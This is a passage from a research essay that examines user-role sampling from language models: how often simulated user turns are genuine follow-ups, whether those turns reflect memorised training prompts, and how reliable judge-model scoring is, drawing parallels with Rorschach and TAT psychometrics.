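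gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 also behaved similarly in a way that the labels don't show. After solving a problem about the fibre needed for a robe, gpt-oss-120b began the user's turn with the marker that opens its private reasoning, then checked that its answer met the required format and length. The judge labelled this a restatement of the answer, but it reads more like planning. After writing a résumé, GLM-4.7 began the user's turn with "Here's a thinking process". Both models kept writing as the assistant after the role marker had changed, which is an extreme form of the style carry-over described in the previous section.

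Some of the turns that count as genuine follow-ups have the same fault. In one, gpt-oss-120b used its private reasoning format to work out whether a molecule was chiral, which its answer had left unresolved. The turn meets the definition because it builds on the conversation, but no person asking for help would write it. The two gpt-oss models' follow-up rates of 17% to 21% on GPQA Diamond at T = 0 may therefore overstate how often they simulated a user.

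A projective reading interprets a simulated user, so a researcher has to discard copies, planning text and assistant text before looking for hostility or trust. This can leave very few turns. GLM-4.7's complaint about the cover letter, for example, came from the 2% to 3% of its turns that were genuine follow-ups. If 2% of 1,000 turns are usable, the researcher has 20, and one extra hostile turn changes the hostile share by five percentage points. The usable turns may also come from unusual conversations. If one model produces them mostly after faulty answers and another after all kinds of answers, any difference in their hostility will partly reflect the difference in answers.

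In 2024, when Xu and colleagues extended *Magpie* to conversations of several turns, their models, especially the one with 8 billion parameters, sometimes stopped writing as the user. They added a system prompt to keep the model in the role. This works for making training data, but as described earlier, the prompt supplies part of the user's character.

### Altering the answer

If a user turn reacts to the assistant's answer, it should change when the answer does. Shekkizhar and colleagues altered the answer in two ways. First, they cut a quarter of its tokens or 25 tokens, whichever was more, from the end. Second, they left the answer intact and added a general question such as "What do you think?". The table gives follow-up rates before and after each change, and its last column gives the share of user turns whose wording changed at all with the added question.

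| Model | GSM8K, answer cut short | GPQA Diamond, answer cut short | IFBench, question added | Turns changed by the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% → 0.0% | 1.0% → 1.0% | 1.0% → 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.8% → 4.9% | 2.0% → 2.0% | 7.7% → 4.7% | 40.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 1.2% → 5.8% | 1.0% → 18.7% | 1.0% → 6.0% | 97.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0% → 24.2% | 20.7% → 65.7% | 1.3% → 25.7% | 99.0% |
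| GLM-4.7 | 1.0% → 55.0% | 2.0% → 39.4% | 4.7% → 5.0% | 99.0% |

The starting rate of 1.0% for gpt-oss-20b on GPQA Diamond is doubtful. The researchers' full results give 20.7% without any alteration. If that is correct, cutting the answer short did not raise the rate at all.

GLM-4.7's rise to 55% shows that it can write a user's reply when the conversation calls for one. In one GSM8K case, the assistant's solution broke off after the word "Price", and the simulated user wrote, "Complete your answer." After a complete and correct solution, a person has much less to say and may well leave. User-role sampling doesn't give the simulated user that option, because the model has to write another message once the marker opens the user's turn.

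Almost anyone would ask for the missing part of an answer that was cut short, so cutting answers short is a good test of a model's ability but reveals little about its disposition. It is also unclear how many of gpt-oss-120b's new follow-ups were requests from a user and how many were attempts to finish the solution. Such attempts could also count as building on the conversation.

Qwen3.5-27B's results point more clearly the other way. Adding a question to the assistant's answer left about 94% of the model's user turns exactly the same, so those turns can't reflect how it expects a person to react to the question. The question could still have changed the model's less likely user turns, which sampling at T = 0 doesn't show. Repeating the experiment at T = 1 would show whether it did.

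A change in wording doesn't establish a reaction either. GLM-4.7 reworded 99% of its turns when the question appeared, but its follow-up rate hardly changed. Real reactions are easy to recognise, as when its simulated user responded to a poem that ended with "What do you think?" by saying, "The poem is great, but I requested at least 350 words."

### Training the assistant changes its users

Shekkizhar and colleagues then tried to raise the follow-up rate through training. They trained Qwen3.5-2B with CollabLLM, a method that rewards an assistant for how well a whole conversation goes. From 200 difficult mathematics problems, they made about 5,000 training examples, with conversations of around five turns. One version learned to imitate the assistant's turns in these conversations. The other generated its own answers, and reinforcement learning favoured those that led to better conversations.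 Neither version was trained directly to write user turns.

Both imitation and reinforcement increased the rate of follow-ups. On IFBench, the rate rose from 1% to 48% with imitation and to 10% with reinforcement. On GPQA Diamond, it rose from 2% to 46% with imitation and 9.1% with reinforcement. On HealthBench, a set of real health conversations, it rose from 36.7% to 54.4% with imitation and 46.5% with reinforcement. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 62.9% to 40.3% with imitation but rose slightly, to 67.4%, with reinforcement.

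This is direct evidence that training aimed at the assistant can change the users a model simulates, but it does not show that the users changed because the assistant became more collaborative. The training conversations included user replies to the assistant's answers, so the model may have learned only that users can reply to an answer. To test this, a researcher could train a third version of the model on the same user messages with curt, uncooperative answers. If its follow-up rate rose just as much, the assistant's manner would not be the cause.

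### Can training formats explain the missing users?

Shekkizhar and colleagues consider three ways a model's training format could cause low follow-up rates. The first is that developers may have trained the model mostly on single questions with single answers, so the marker for a user turn nearly always came before a new question. They accept that this may be true and count it as part of their finding, because such training would have failed to prepare the model for conversation. That is reasonable if the purpose is to judge a conversational partner. But this possibility is a serious problem for a projective reading, because a habit of starting new questions would then result from how developers arranged their data and would not be evidence of how the model regards users.

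Another explanation is that the marker closing the assistant's turn in the chat template may signal that the whole conversation is over. The researchers point out that the Qwen3.5 models share a template but have follow-up rates between 0% and 13.1% across sizes and benchmarks at T = 0. This rules out the template as the only cause, but some models could have learned the same convention more strongly than others. The experiment with shortened answers is better evidence against this explanation, because GLM-4.7 often wrote a reaction even though the closing marker was still there.

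Finally, one model family may have learned that the user marker introduces an independent request, and another that it continues the conversation. The developers have not released the post-training data, so Shekkizhar and colleagues could not rule this out. They note that follow-up rates were much higher, between 19% and 48%, when the models completed real conversations. But those conversations differ from the benchmarks in subject and length, and an earlier human reply may have shown the model what the marker meant. A simple test would be to put one short exchange, including a follow-up, before each benchmark question. If the follow-up rate then rose sharply, the meaning of the marker would be the likely reason.

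The researchers limit their conclusions to what the models write. A network could represent much about how a person will react and still produce a copy of the question, if it was never trained to use that information in a user turn. They compare this with a 2024 study by Yuling Gu and colleagues, in which leading models inferred what characters in a story knew more than 95% of the time but predicted the characters' behaviour less than half the time. The probes that Yida Chen and colleagues trained on a chat model's activations, described earlier, also found information about the user that need not appear in the text. A model that never writes a believable user may therefore still represent information about its users, and user-role sampling is the wrong method for finding it.

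### Prompts that come back from training

One problem with believable user turns is that they may repeat prompts from the model's training. Xu and colleagues conjectured that models memorise the distribution of training instructions, but they did not establish this. They trained a Llama 3 8B model that had only been pre-trained on 300,000 requests drawn from empty user turns, together with answers. It performed about as well as Meta's own chat version on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions. This result suggests that the requests were useful for training, but not that they were memorised, and Meta had not published the data needed to check.

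Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) made that check in *Extracting alignment data in open models*, using OLMo 2, whose developers released its training data. They gave the 13-billion-parameter version only the tokens that open a user's turn and generated a million samples, most of which contained a question and an answer. They then compared each sample with about 939,000 examples from the model's post-training.

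The researchers compared texts using an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list is a vector of length 1, so the similarity of two texts is the dot product of their vectors, and identical texts score 1. They treated a sample as memorised if its best match scored at least 0.95, a threshold they chose by reading examples.

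Some of the matches are hard to explain except as memorisation. One sample was a question about how much a man had borrowed from a bank if he paid 5,400 rupees in simple interest over three years at 12%, and a training example contained the same question almost word for word. Another was about a girl named Emily who was 54 inches tall, but 55 in the training example. Barbero and colleagues estimate that comparing characters instead of meanings would undercount memorised samples by at least a factor of ten.

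The average sample is much less striking. Among 1,000 samples that began with the user marker, the mean score of the best match was 0.892, against 0.857 for samples that began with only the token that starts any document. The marker appears to bring the output closer to the post-training data, which supports the conjecture of Xu and colleagues. But even texts with different content score fairly high. A question about a Kurt Weill song scored 0.75 against one about a Stephen Sondheim song, and two different word problems about hiring a car scored 0.90. A typical sample therefore resembles a training example in subject and format without being a copy of it. The researchers show a histogram of the scores but don't state what share reached 0.95. They also scored the question and answer together, so the figures don't measure user turns alone.

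Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning, also reproduced some of its training questions exactly. The probability of some questions rose from around 10⁻¹¹ before training to 10⁻⁵ after it. This is surprising because reinforcement learning rewards a model's answers and does not directly train it to produce the questions.

Barbero and colleagues offer a tentative explanation, which also applies when developers mask the user's messages. Let Q be a question, A its answer, and θ the model's parameters. Training on the answer alone moves the parameters by a small step of size η in the direction g_A, which is the direction that most increases log P(A | Q). Let g_Q be the direction that most increases log P(Q). After the step,

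log P(Q; θ′) ≈ log P(Q; θ) + η (g_A · g_Q).

If the dot product is positive, the question becomes more probable even though nobody trained the model to write it. A question about dividing polynomials shares much of its vocabulary with its worked answer, so the same changes would plausibly make both more probable. In the same way, the user messages in Qwen3.5-2B's collaborative training may have become more probable while the model learned the answers.

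Memorisation can also be confused with the assistant's style leaking into the simulated user. Barbero and colleagues obtained a user turn from Qwen2.5 7B that began "Okay, so I need to figure out the value", and they present it as resembling a training example. Similar openings from Qwen 3 32B's simulated users appeared in the previous section as an example of leakage. Both explanations fit the text, and nobody can choose between them without the training data.

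### Separating memory from expectation

Finding a user turn in the training data does not prove that the model memorised it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) took passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted them from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of them. Many had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others followed a predictable pattern, such as counting. When the researchers also deleted passages that partly overlapped with the originals, the figure fell to about 1%.

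What a match needs is a baseline. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, obtain one by scoring comparable texts that the model never saw. Write score(s) for the probability the model gives to a suspected training text s, and W_1 to W_N for the unseen texts. Then

p(s) = (1 + number of W_i with score(W_i) ≥ score(s)) / (N + 1).

If only 3 of 199 unseen prompts score as high as the suspect, p is 4/200, or 0.02, and the suspect counts as remembered under a test that allows 5% false positives. A high p is not evidence that the model has forgotten the text, since another way of prompting might recover it. The test also depends on how well the unseen prompts match the training prompts. If the unseen prompts were harder or more unusual, training prompts that are merely predictable would look remembered.

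This matters most for short texts, and user turns are often short. On Wikipedia passages, Cooper and colleagues found that OLMo 2 32B reproduced unseen ten-token endings about 24% as often as it reproduced endings from its training data. The complaint about the cover letter is not much longer than ten tokens, so finding it word for word in GLM-4.7's training data would prove little. Barbero and colleagues did not score unseen prompts. Someone could repeat their experiment with prompts that OLMo 2's developers had prepared in the same way but left out of training, and measure how often a sample reaches a similarity of 0.95 with one of them.

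Stock phrases call for another comparison. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, divide the probability of a text after its original opening by its average probability after many other openings. Between 55% and 90% of the sequences that earlier methods would have called memorised failed this test, because they were likely almost anywhere. For a user turn u in a conversation c, the corresponding ratio is

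P(u | c) / average of P(u | c′) over other conversations c′.

"Thanks" would have a low ratio, and the complaint about the concise letter would have a high one. Tiwari and colleagues treat a high ratio as a sign of memory, but a real reaction to the letter would also have a high ratio. To distinguish the two, a researcher can change a detail of the conversation. If the assistant labels its letters "brief" and "detailed" instead of "concise" and "long", a reaction should use the new words, while a remembered line should keep the old ones or become much less likely. The same check works on the copied questions from Qwen3.5. If the researcher changes the numbers in a GSM8K problem and the user turn repeats the new numbers, the model copied them from the conversation rather than recalling them from training.

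The most direct control is to train models with and without the prompts in question. *TRAP* (2026) describes a version that needs only two models. The developer splits the data in half at random and trains one model on each half, using the same method. Each prompt is then in the training data of only one model, and the difference between the probabilities the two models give it estimates the effect of training on it. One pair of models gives a noisy estimate for any single prompt, but an average over thousands of prompts would be more reliable. If both models simulated impatient users at the same rate, no individual prompt could be responsible. The impatience might still come from the general style of the training prompts, which both halves share. To test that, the developer would have to replace the prompts with ones from a different source.

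All these comparisons have to keep the role markers in the same place. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) found that putting an assistant marker between the start of a training text and its continuation greatly lowered measured memorisation in every model tested. A researcher who looks for a training prompt in the assistant's turn could therefore miss one that the model reproduces in the user's turn.

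Removing the markers shows what a model tends to write when there is no user to simulate. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave 16 models short neutral openings such as "Actually," without a chat template. More than half of what the gpt-oss models wrote was programming or mathematics. The Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, which Kwon and Zou suspect came from the models' training data. These preferences did not track ability, since gpt-oss almost never wrote about law but was not clearly worse than the others on legal benchmarks. A researcher who finds that a Qwen model fills empty user turns with exam questions should therefore first check whether it writes them just as often without the user markers.

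## Whether repeated probes and different scorers agree

Suppose a researcher has removed the copied questions and remembered training prompts, and finds that 14% of a model's remaining user turns are hostile. That figure is only worth interpreting if another round of sampling, or another judge, would give roughly the same one. Psychologists call this property reliability and measure it in three main ways:

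- Agreement between scorers is the extent to which two people, or two judge models, give the same scores to the same responses.
- Test-retest stability is the extent to which respondents who score high the first time also score high when they take the test again.
- Internal consistency is the extent to which the parts of one test agree, so that people who score high on one picture also score high on the others.

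A test can do well on one kind of agreement and badly on another. For example, two scorers may agree perfectly about a story that the respondent would not tell if tested again.

Reliability also limits validity, which here means the correlation between a test score and whatever the test should predict. Write an observed score X as T + E, where T is the respondent's true score, the average they would get over endless repetitions, and E is error. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from true scores, ρ_X = Var(T) / Var(X). If the errors in two measures X and Y are unrelated, then

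r_XY = r_T × √(ρ_X × ρ_Y),

where r_XY is the correlation between the observed scores and r_T the correlation between the true ones. Since r_T can't exceed 1, r_XY can't exceed √(ρ_X × ρ_Y). A test with a reliability of .45 can therefore correlate at most √(.45 × 1), or about .67, with a perfectly measured criterion. If the criterion has a reliability of only .70, the ceiling falls to .56.

In a study of language models, each model is one respondent, and reliability measures how well the probe distinguishes the models. If every model had the same true rate of hostile user turns, reliability would be zero no matter how many turns the researcher sampled, because all the variation in the scores would be noise. A study of a single model can give a standard error but not a reliability coefficient.

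### Scoring inkblots

Rorschach scorers classify each response by features such as what the person saw, which part of the blot they used and whether colour or shading influenced the response. Most use the Comprehensive System, which the psychologist John Exner published in 1974 to give the test standard rules. For years psychologists accepted Exner's claim that scoring reliability was above .85 across the whole system.

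Acklin and colleagues tested this in 2000. Two graduate students, each with at least three years' experience with the system, scored records from 20 patients and 20 non-patients on about 95 variables. According to Lilienfeld and colleagues, the median reliability in both groups was in the low .80s, about half of the variables fell below .85, and the worst were around .20. The widely used Schizophrenia Index reached only .45 in one group and .56 in the other. The .45 figure gives a ceiling of .67, which accounts only for scoring error. Any instability in the patients' responses would lower it further.

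Acklin's team considered scoring reliability above .60 acceptable. Lilienfeld and colleagues reply that .60 may be enough for comparing groups in research but is too low for decisions about one person, and they note that every subtest of the standard adult intelligence test has a scoring reliability of at least .90. Similarly, a judge reliable enough to compare the average of eight models with the average of eight others may not be reliable enough to label one model as expecting hostility.

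Gregory Meyer, a defender of the system, had published higher estimates in 1997, with a median of .89. Critics objected that he had measured agreement on groups of related scores, and Acklin's data showed that agreement on a group could look excellent while agreement on individual scores within it was poor. Meyer then worked with Exner and others on a larger study of individual scores. *An Examination of Interrater Reliability for Scoring the Rorschach Comprehensive System* (Meyer, Hilsenroth and colleagues, 2002) found a median reliability of .93 across 219 patient records, and .87 for the Schizophrenia Index. Experienced researchers agreed more closely (.96) than students did (.85).

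Part of the gap between .45 and .87 may be due to chance. Meyer and colleagues calculate that a coefficient of .50 from 20 records is compatible with a true value from about .09 to .77. The people in a small sample may also happen to be all alike on some score, which makes it impossible to show that scorers can tell them apart.

Another objection was that researchers score more carefully than busy clinicians. Wood, Lilienfeld and colleagues (2001), in *Coming to Grips With Negative Evidence for the Comprehensive System*, complained that nobody knew how reliable scoring was in ordinary practice. One of Meyer and colleagues' samples addressed this. Researchers rescored 69 records that clinicians at a psychiatric hospital had scored in their daily work, and the median reliability was .95. This is good evidence that trained clinicians can agree, although a single specialised hospital may not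 be typical.

One experiment in the same study is directly relevant to the use of judge models. Meyer and colleagues gave random wrong scores to some of the responses in 57 scored records, then compared the altered records with the originals. Even with 30% of the responses altered, the median reliability of each person's totals was .82. A record held about 24 responses, so random errors in opposite directions largely cancelled out.

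Two scorers can also reach the same totals without agreeing on any response, because errors can cancel. Suppose a person gives six responses that involve colour. One scorer judges that shape matters more than colour in the first three and less in the last three, and the other judges the opposite. Both count three of each.

Systematic errors don't cancel out as more responses are collected. A scorer who misunderstands a rule will distort every record in the same direction.

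### Judge models as scorers

Shekkizhar and colleagues had AI researchers label packets of 100 user turns, and the 90.5% agreement between these readers and the judge, gpt-5.4-mini, is flattering. Most turns were not follow-ups, so two judges who usually answered "no" would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each judge had given the same share of "yes" answers at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The pooled kappa was .726, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 65% agreement.

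Agreement between scorers, measured by kappa, was .766 on an ordinary mix of turns and .688 on a set that included many difficult ones. It was much lower, at .481, for the eight descriptive labels. The overall follow-up rates are therefore more trustworthy than the breakdown of what the models wrote instead.

A kappa of .726 is hard to evaluate because Shekkizhar and colleagues did not compute how well the human readers agreed with one another. If two people would also agree at about .73, the judge agrees with a person as well as another person would, but if they would agree at .95, the judge makes many mistakes that a person would avoid. The figure may also be slightly too high, because the researchers chose gpt-5.4-mini partly for its agreement with these same readers.

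The judge used previously, gpt-5.4-nano, was smaller. When both judges labelled the same 7,815 turns, they agreed on 81.7% of them, with a kappa of .480. The smaller judge labelled 26.6% of the turns as genuine follow-ups, and the larger one labelled 18.5%.

The smaller judge was more lenient towards some models than others, so switching judges changed the comparisons between models. The Qwen models' rates stayed level or rose slightly, while those of gpt-oss and GLM-4.7 fell sharply. The rate for gpt-oss-120b fell from 43.0% to 16.1% on Coval, a set of real conversations, and from 21.2% to 4.8% on HealthBench. The researchers therefore warn against treating this model's earlier lead on Coval as robust. The drop may have occurred because gpt-oss-120b often continues its private reasoning in the user's turn, which a lenient judge could mistake for a user engaging with the answer.

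The two judges still disagreed after their scores were averaged over many turns. On a random portion of the data, the follow-up rates they gave each model on each dataset correlated at .64. Each rate was an average of roughly 100 to 300 turns, so random mistakes should have mostly cancelled out. The sample size suggests that the correlation rests on only ten rates, which makes it imprecise, but it is consistent with a judge systematically favoring certain models' output.

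A larger judge isn't necessarily better. On the packet with many difficult turns, the full-sized GPT-5.4 agreed with the human readers at a kappa of .481, well below gpt-5.4-mini's. The two models agreed with each other at .722 on another set of hard cases. Models from one family may share the same mistakes, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

All these figures concern whether a user turn reacts to the conversation, which is a fairly simple decision. Judging hostility or trust takes more interpretation. A researcher who wants to measure them can't rely on the kappa from the follow-up study and would need at least two people to label each turn in a new sample.

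### Longer responses and higher scores

Scorers can agree perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. In the Rorschach, people may give as many responses as they like. Someone who gives 28 responses has twice as many chances to mention something aggressive or morbid as someone who gives 14, so talkative people can appear more disturbed. Lilienfeld and colleagues cite a 1993 study of psychiatric patients in which Meyer found that several indexes correlated with the number of responses, from .25 for the Suicide Constellation to .60 for the Hypervigilance Index.

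Psychologists have proposed several ways to control the number of responses in an inkblot test. In the 1960s Wayne Holtzman designed a test with 45 inkblots and exactly one response to each, but clinicians largely ignored it. Meyer later suggested two responses to each of the original ten Rorschach cards. *A Comparison Between Comprehensive System & Rorschach Performance Assessment System Administration* reports that Exner considered a limit when he created the Comprehensive System but decided against it because the number of responses varied less in his data than in other people's. Later research showed that records with fewer than 14 responses had limited retest reliability.

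Dividing each score by the number of responses is a simpler correction. The Comprehensive System uses ratios for some scores, but Lilienfeld and colleagues point out that many others have no such adjustment.

User turns have the same problem when they differ in length. Suppose every sentence a model writes as the user has the same independent chance q of being hostile, and the judge marks a whole turn as hostile if any sentence in it is. For a turn of n sentences, the chance of being marked is

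1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 3%, the rate is about 6% for turns of two sentences and 26% for turns of ten. Two models with identical habits would therefore look very different if one wrote longer messages. Longer turns could also raise the follow-up rate, because they have more opportunities to refer to something specific in the conversation. The long passages of reasoning that gpt-oss sometimes writes in the user's place would then be more likely to count as follow-ups.

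It is better to let turn length vary, report it, and check whether a difference between models remains when the judge sees only the first sentence of each turn. Making every turn the same length could hide part of how a model portrays users, because brevity can be part of the portrayal. GLM-4.7's complaint about the cover letter, for example, would no longer be curt if the researcher required five sentences.

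### Taking the test again

Researchers also dispute the Rorschach's retest reliability. Lilienfeld and colleagues report that retest coefficients in publications by Exner and his colleagues usually ranged from .30 to .90, with medians in the .70s or .80s. However, researchers had published retest results for only about 40% of the variables in Exner's system, and independent teams often found much lower values. In *A Rorschach Stability Study in a Nonpatient Adult Sample* (2006), Serge Sultan and colleagues tested 75 French adults twice, three months apart. The median retest correlation was only .53, and scoring error can't explain most of that instability because the scorers agreed closely on most variables.

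Scores for emotion and coping changed more than scores for personality and thinking. Some of this could be real change, since a person's mood may differ between March and June. A retest alone can't show whether the scores changed because the person's mood changed or because the measure is poor.

With a language model, a researcher can hold the respondent fixed. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled questionnaire answers twice from 500 simulated survey respondents, each defined by its own fixed set of internal numbers. The two sets of scores had mean correlations of .63 to .69, close to the .65 to .85 that is typical when people retake short personality questionnaires. The researchers avoid calling this test-retest reliability because they repeated only the random draw, while retests of people also include changes in the person and the occasion.

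Setting the temperature to 0 can make repeated probes appear to agree almost perfectly, as *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) notes. Even a meaningless user turn can then repeat word for word. Some variation can remain, because rounding errors may differ between runs and companies may update a model without notice. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends repeated runs even at temperature 0. It also recommends rewording the prompt without changing its meaning, which psychologists call testing parallel forms.

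Most of the evidence on how stable models' traits are comes from personality questionnaires. In *PTCBENCH* (2026), the reliability of a single run ranged from .67 for GPT-4o-mini to .96 for Gemini, and averaging several runs raised it above .91 for every system. Adding prompts that placed the model in a particular situation lowered single-run reliability for every system, for example from .87 to .79 for Claude and from .96 to .86 for Gemini.

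Shao, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, gave nine models seven questionnaires, five times each in Chinese and in English. Repeated runs in the same language agreed well. A classifier could identify which model had produced the answers in a run it had not seen before about 82% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. When it was trained on one language and tested on the other, its accuracy was at most 78%. Much of what distinguished the models carried over between languages, but their scores shifted.

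Shao and colleagues also used a second prompt with the same meaning as the first. The scores and the number of unanswered questions changed, by different amounts for different models. They ran the second prompt about two months after the first, so some of the change might have come from updates to the models.

Their results also show that missing answers can make a stability figure harder to interpret. After up to five attempts per question, 13% of questions still had no usable answer, ranging from 2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite to 38% for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers was regular enough that a classifier could often identify a model from it alone. A researcher who discards unusable user turns should therefore also report how many there were and whether that number is stable, because it may distinguish the models better than the remaining turns do.

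A stable score can come from the prompt instead of the model. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that when models were assigned a persona, their Openness scores in independent sessions correlated at .61. This was roughly ten times the correlation in the study's other condition, though Conscientiousness hardly changed. The same persona evidently led to the same answers. *From Prompts to Constructs* uses "prompt archaeology" for the risk that researchers mistake features of the prompt for dispositions of the model. Simulated users built from a written description carry the same risk.

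In these studies, the models answered questions about a character, usually themselves. The results may not carry over to simulated user turns, which are longer, less constrained and further from what post-training covers. Shekkizhar and colleagues sampled only one turn per conversation at each temperature, so their data can't be used to measure how well repeated samples from the same conversation agree.

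### Can an inconsistent test be valid?

A long argument about the Thematic Apperception Test centred on its internal consistency. In 1953 David McClelland, John Atkinson and colleagues published a method for scoring how strongly people's stories express a need for achievement. Respondents wrote about a few pictures, such as one of a schoolboy at a desk with a book in front of him. Scorers agreed well, usually at .80 to .90, but a person's score on one picture was a poor predictor of their score on the next.

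The usual measure of internal consistency is Cronbach's alpha. For k pictures whose scores vary equally and have an average correlation of r, it is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

In an influential 1972 critique, Doris Entwisle concluded that alpha for these achievement scores rarely exceeded .30 to .40. With four pictures, an alpha of .35 means that the average correlation between scores on any two pictures is only about .12.

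Atkinson replied that a measure can be valid without being internally consistent. Suppose a person who writes at length about success for one picture has less to say about it for the next. Let T be the person's need for achievement, and let the two scores be T/2 + D and T/2 − D, where D is unrelated to T and varies between people. The scores add up to T, so their total is a perfect measure of the need. But if D varies as much as T/2 does, the two scores are uncorrelated and alpha is zero.

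The example is consistent with the ceiling formula. The total has a reliability of 1, which alpha underestimates because it is calculated as if errors on different pictures were unrelated, when here they offset each other. Atkinson's reply is therefore mathematically sound, and the remaining question is whether people actually respond this way.

If they do, the total should be stable even though the individual scores aren't. But retest correlations for achievement scores over several weeks were only about .30. David Winter and Abigail Stewart suggested in 1977 that people taking the test again feel obliged to invent new stories. They retested students on a related measure, the need for power. The correlation was .61 among students told to write stories as similar as possible to their first ones, and .27 among those told to write different ones.

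When Kraiger, Hakel and Cornelius repeated the experiment in 1984, they found the opposite. The correlation was .38 for students told to write similar stories, .52 for those told to write unique ones, and .02 for those given no instructions about similarity. Lilienfeld and colleagues consider the problem largely unresolved. A correlation of .02 under the test's ordinary conditions is hard to reconcile with a stable need.

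Phebe Cramer made a different defence in 1999, arguing that internal consistency is the wrong standard because the pictures, unlike the questions in a personality scale, were never supposed to measure the same trait. Lilienfeld and colleagues answer that, if so, there is no reason to add the scores together.

Atkinson's defence applies only when one response influences the next, so it doesn't cover independent samples from a fixed model. If a researcher draws 50 user turns separately from the same context, each draw starts from the same parameters and text, and no turn affects another. The errors therefore can't systematically offset one another. If the turns disagree, a single turn is a weak measure of the model.

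The defence could apply when the turns share a context. A simulated user who has already complained about an answer may not complain again later in the same conversation. A list of ten possible user messages written in one output is also a poor substitute for ten separate samples. The model can read the earlier messages as it writes the later ones, and may vary them just for the sake of variety, as Winter and Stewart's students were thought to do.

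Cramer's defence applies more easily here, because different conversations may bring out different dispositions. A model might simulate impatient users after incomplete factual answers and trusting users after medical advice. The objection to her argument also applies. If rates of impatience in the two situations are unrelated across models, the researcher should report them separately, since their average would not describe a single tendency.

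### How many samples, and of what?

Since separate samples are independent, it is easy to work out what averaging them achieves. If one sample has a reliability of ρ_1, the average of k samples has a reliability of

ρ_k = k × ρ_1 / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ_1).

This is the Spearman-Brown formula, which has the same form as the formula for alpha. With a single-sample reliability of .10, a researcher needs 36 samples to reach .80, because 3.6 / 4.5 = .80. The *PTCBENCH* figures also fit the formula. Averaging five runs that each have a reliability of .67 would give .91, the value reported for GPT-4o-mini.

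For uncommon behaviour, even a single-sample reliability of .10 is optimistic. Suppose the average model writes a hostile user turn 10% of the time, and the models' true rates have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The variance between models is 0.03², or 0.0009. Each turn is either hostile or not, so the variance of individual results is 0.10 × 0.90, or 0.09. The reliability of one sample is the ratio of the two, .01, and reaching .80 takes 396 samples from each model.

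Extra samples reduce only the error that varies from sample to sample. Suppose the assistant's answer in the chosen conversation opens with an apology, and one model tends to write irritated users after apologies. This quirk will affect all 396 samples. The researcher will get a precise estimate of what the model does after that answer and may mistake it for a general tendency to write irritated users.

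To find out how much of a score depends on the prompt, a researcher can give the same prompts to every model, draw several samples from each and have several judges score all of them. Each score is then the sum of an overall average and separate contributions from the model, the prompt, the judge, the particular sample and leftover error. Two combinations also matter. V_mp is the variance that arises because prompts affect models differently, and V_mj is the variance that arises because judges treat models differently. If V_m is the variance between models, V_s the variance between samples and V_e the leftover variance, the reliability of a model's average score is

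ρ = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/n_p + V_mj/n_j + V_s/(n_p × n_s) + V_e/(n_p × n_s × n_j)),

where n_p is the number of prompts, n_s the number of samples per prompt and n_j the number of judges. A prompt that produces more hostility from every model equally does no harm to the comparison, and neither does a judge who is equally strict with every model, so neither appears in the formula.

The table uses invented variances of V_m = 1, V_mp = 2, V_mj = 0.5, V_s = 5.5 and V_e = 1. With these values, a single turn scored by one judge has a reliability of .10.

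| Prompts | Samples per prompt | Judges | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | .10 |
| 1 | 36 | 1 | .27 |
| 1 | 10,000 | 1 | .29 |
| 36 | 1 | 1 | .58 |
| 36 | 1 | 3 | .72 |
| 100 | 1 | 3 | .80 |

With a single prompt, 36 samples give a reliability of .27, whereas the Spearman-Brown formula would give .80 if all the error were sampling noise. Increasing the number of samples to 10,000 barely helps. Spreading the same 36 samples over 36 prompts more than doubles the reliability, and after that the judges become the main limit.

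A real study would first have to estimate the variances. It would need at least two samples per prompt from each model to separate the prompt's effect on that model from random variation between samples, and every judge would have to score the same turns. Twenty models, 40 prompts and five samples per prompt would produce 4,000 user turns, and three judges would give 12,000 scores. The 40 prompts could be ten situations, each worded four ways. If the models' scores changed mainly with the wording, the probe would be unreliable in the ordinary sense. If they changed mainly with the situation, the models might have dispositions specific to certain situations, which a single average would hide.

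Shekkizhar and colleagues' results suggest that V_mj can be large, because changing the judge lowered one model's rate by 27 percentage points but barely changed the rates of others. The formula assumes that judges err independently, so using three judges from the same family may reduce this error by much less than a factor of three. It would be safer to use judges from different developers and have human readers score a few hundred of the turns.

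## What counts as a normal simulated user

Suppose 14% of a model's simulated users are hostile, and this figure holds across several judges and a wide range of prompts. The figure is reliable, but a researcher can't tell whether it is high or low without norms, the distribution of scores in a reference population. The model's users are unusually gentle if 30% of real people would be hostile in the same conversations, but unusually hostile if only 2% would be.

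With norms, a score x becomes

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ is the mean of the reference population and σ its standard deviation. Suppose the hostile rates of other models average 6%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. A rate of 14% then gives z = 2.7, which is higher than almost any other model's. But if the reference sample was a poor one, and the correct values are 10% and 5 points, z is only 0.8 and the model is ordinary. The two errors multiply. A mean that is too low puts the model further away, and a standard deviation that is too small makes each point of distance count for more.

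### What went wrong with the Rorschach norms

John Exner published norms with his scoring system for the Rorschach, and by 1993 the adult norms came from 700 people who were not psychiatric patients. The test's supporters counted these norms among its main strengths.

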